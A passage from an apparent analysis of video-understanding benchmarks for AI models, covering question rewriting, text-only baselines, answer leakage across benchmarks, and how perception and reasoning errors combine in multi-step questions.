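These examples suggest a trade-off between asking for explanations and keeping clues out of the answers. Explaining a motive or theme takes a whole phrase or sentence, and longer answers contain more clues. An answer like "blue" contains almost none, but a question with such an answer is usually hard only if the right object is hard to find.

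### Repairing questions with experts

VideoKR-Eval, released in June 2026, is meant to keep knowledge-heavy questions but make them depend on the video. Its designers removed questions that a model could solve from one frame and had experts rewrite others. On a benchmark the audit lists as VideoKR, the score was 23% with text only and 55% with 32 frames, where chance is 14%. Text alone accounted for only 22% of the margin over chance, compared with 80% for SciVideoBench. With one frame, the score was only 30%. If the audit's VideoKR is VideoKR-Eval, these results are good evidence that the changes worked, although the stronger text-only model scored 35%.

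Rewriting questions may do more than filtering alone. A filter can delete a question that states the answer's key premise, but the benchmark then has fewer questions on that subject. An expert who rewrites the question can remove the premise and keep the inference, so the solver has to find the premise in the video. In the kitchen example, the expert would delete everything before "What does he stir in?"

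Removing single-frame questions can also remove questions that require multi-step reasoning. The question about which packet was cheaper per gram takes several steps but needs only one frame, so this filter would remove it. VideoKR-Eval therefore selects for questions that need both reasoning and more than one moment of the video.

Reusing questions also creates a risk that a model trained on one benchmark's published answers could do well on a related one without reasoning or watching the videos. Song and colleagues compared samples of about 300 questions each from VideoKR and SciVideoBench and found 27 near-identical pairs, 23 of which matched word for word. They then gave Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, the eight most similar answered questions from a search that included other benchmarks. It scored about 59 points above chance on SciVideoBench, compared with about 23 points for the best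 attack limited to SciVideoBench's own questions.

### Can a hard reasoning benchmark still measure perception?

Perception may decide most of the score even when every question requires both the video and several inferences. MINERVA's questions were written to require complex reasoning, and each has a reasoning trace. In their error analysis, Nagrani and colleagues found that models failed mainly at finding the right moment and perceiving the video correctly, and less often because of faulty logic.

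The audit's sorting of wrong answers gives a more mixed picture:

| Benchmark | Errors sorted | Perception | Temporal | Spatial | Reasoning and knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMR-V | 72 | 3% | 1% | 0% | 96% |
| Video-MME-v2 | 79 | 8% | 15% | 4% | 73% |
| PerceptionComp | 155 | 27% | 1% | 39% | 33% |

PerceptionComp was designed to make perception the bottleneck, and two thirds of the errors on it came from failing to see something or to understand where things were. On MMR-V, almost every error looked like a failure of reasoning or knowledge. A question about a theme or metaphor leaves less to misperceive, and models seem to process the video only briefly anyway.

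These labels are often uncertain, and the AI judges disagreed about 26% of the MMR-V errors. For example, if a model never mentions the lighters in somebody's hand, it may have failed to detect them, or it may have detected them but not treated them as relevant.

The arithmetic of multi-step questions helps explain why perception can dominate. Suppose a question takes three observations and two inferences, like the one about the tea, and a model has to get all five right. If it makes each observation correctly 80% of the time and each inference 95% of the time, and mistakes are independent, its accuracy before any lucky guesses is

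0.8³ × 0.95² ≈ 46%

Perfect logic would raise accuracy only to 51%, while raising the accuracy of each observation to 90% would bring it to 66%. A benchmark made of such questions does require reasoning, but differences between models like this one would mostly reflect how accurately they perceive the video.

A model that makes 98% of its observations correctly but only 70% of its inferences would also score about 46%, for the opposite reason. Better reasoning would help this model far more than better perception. So what a benchmark measures depends partly on the models being tested, and can change as they improve. If perception improves faster than reasoning, MINERVA or PerceptionComp could become a better test of reasoning even if its questions stay the same.

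Adding steps to a question doesn't separate perception from reasoning. In the shell game, going from four swaps to eight adds four inferences and four chances to misread a swap. A model that reads each swap correctly 90% of the time will read all four correctly 66% of the time and all eight 43% of the time, even if it never makes a logical mistake.

Researchers could separate perception errors from reasoning errors by asking a model the same question twice, first with the clip of the cups and then with a written list of the swaps. A model that answers correctly from the list but not from the clip can do the reasoning but is failing to extract the swaps from the video. If a model fails on the list too, better perception alone won't be enough. For generated clips, researchers can get the list from the program that made them.
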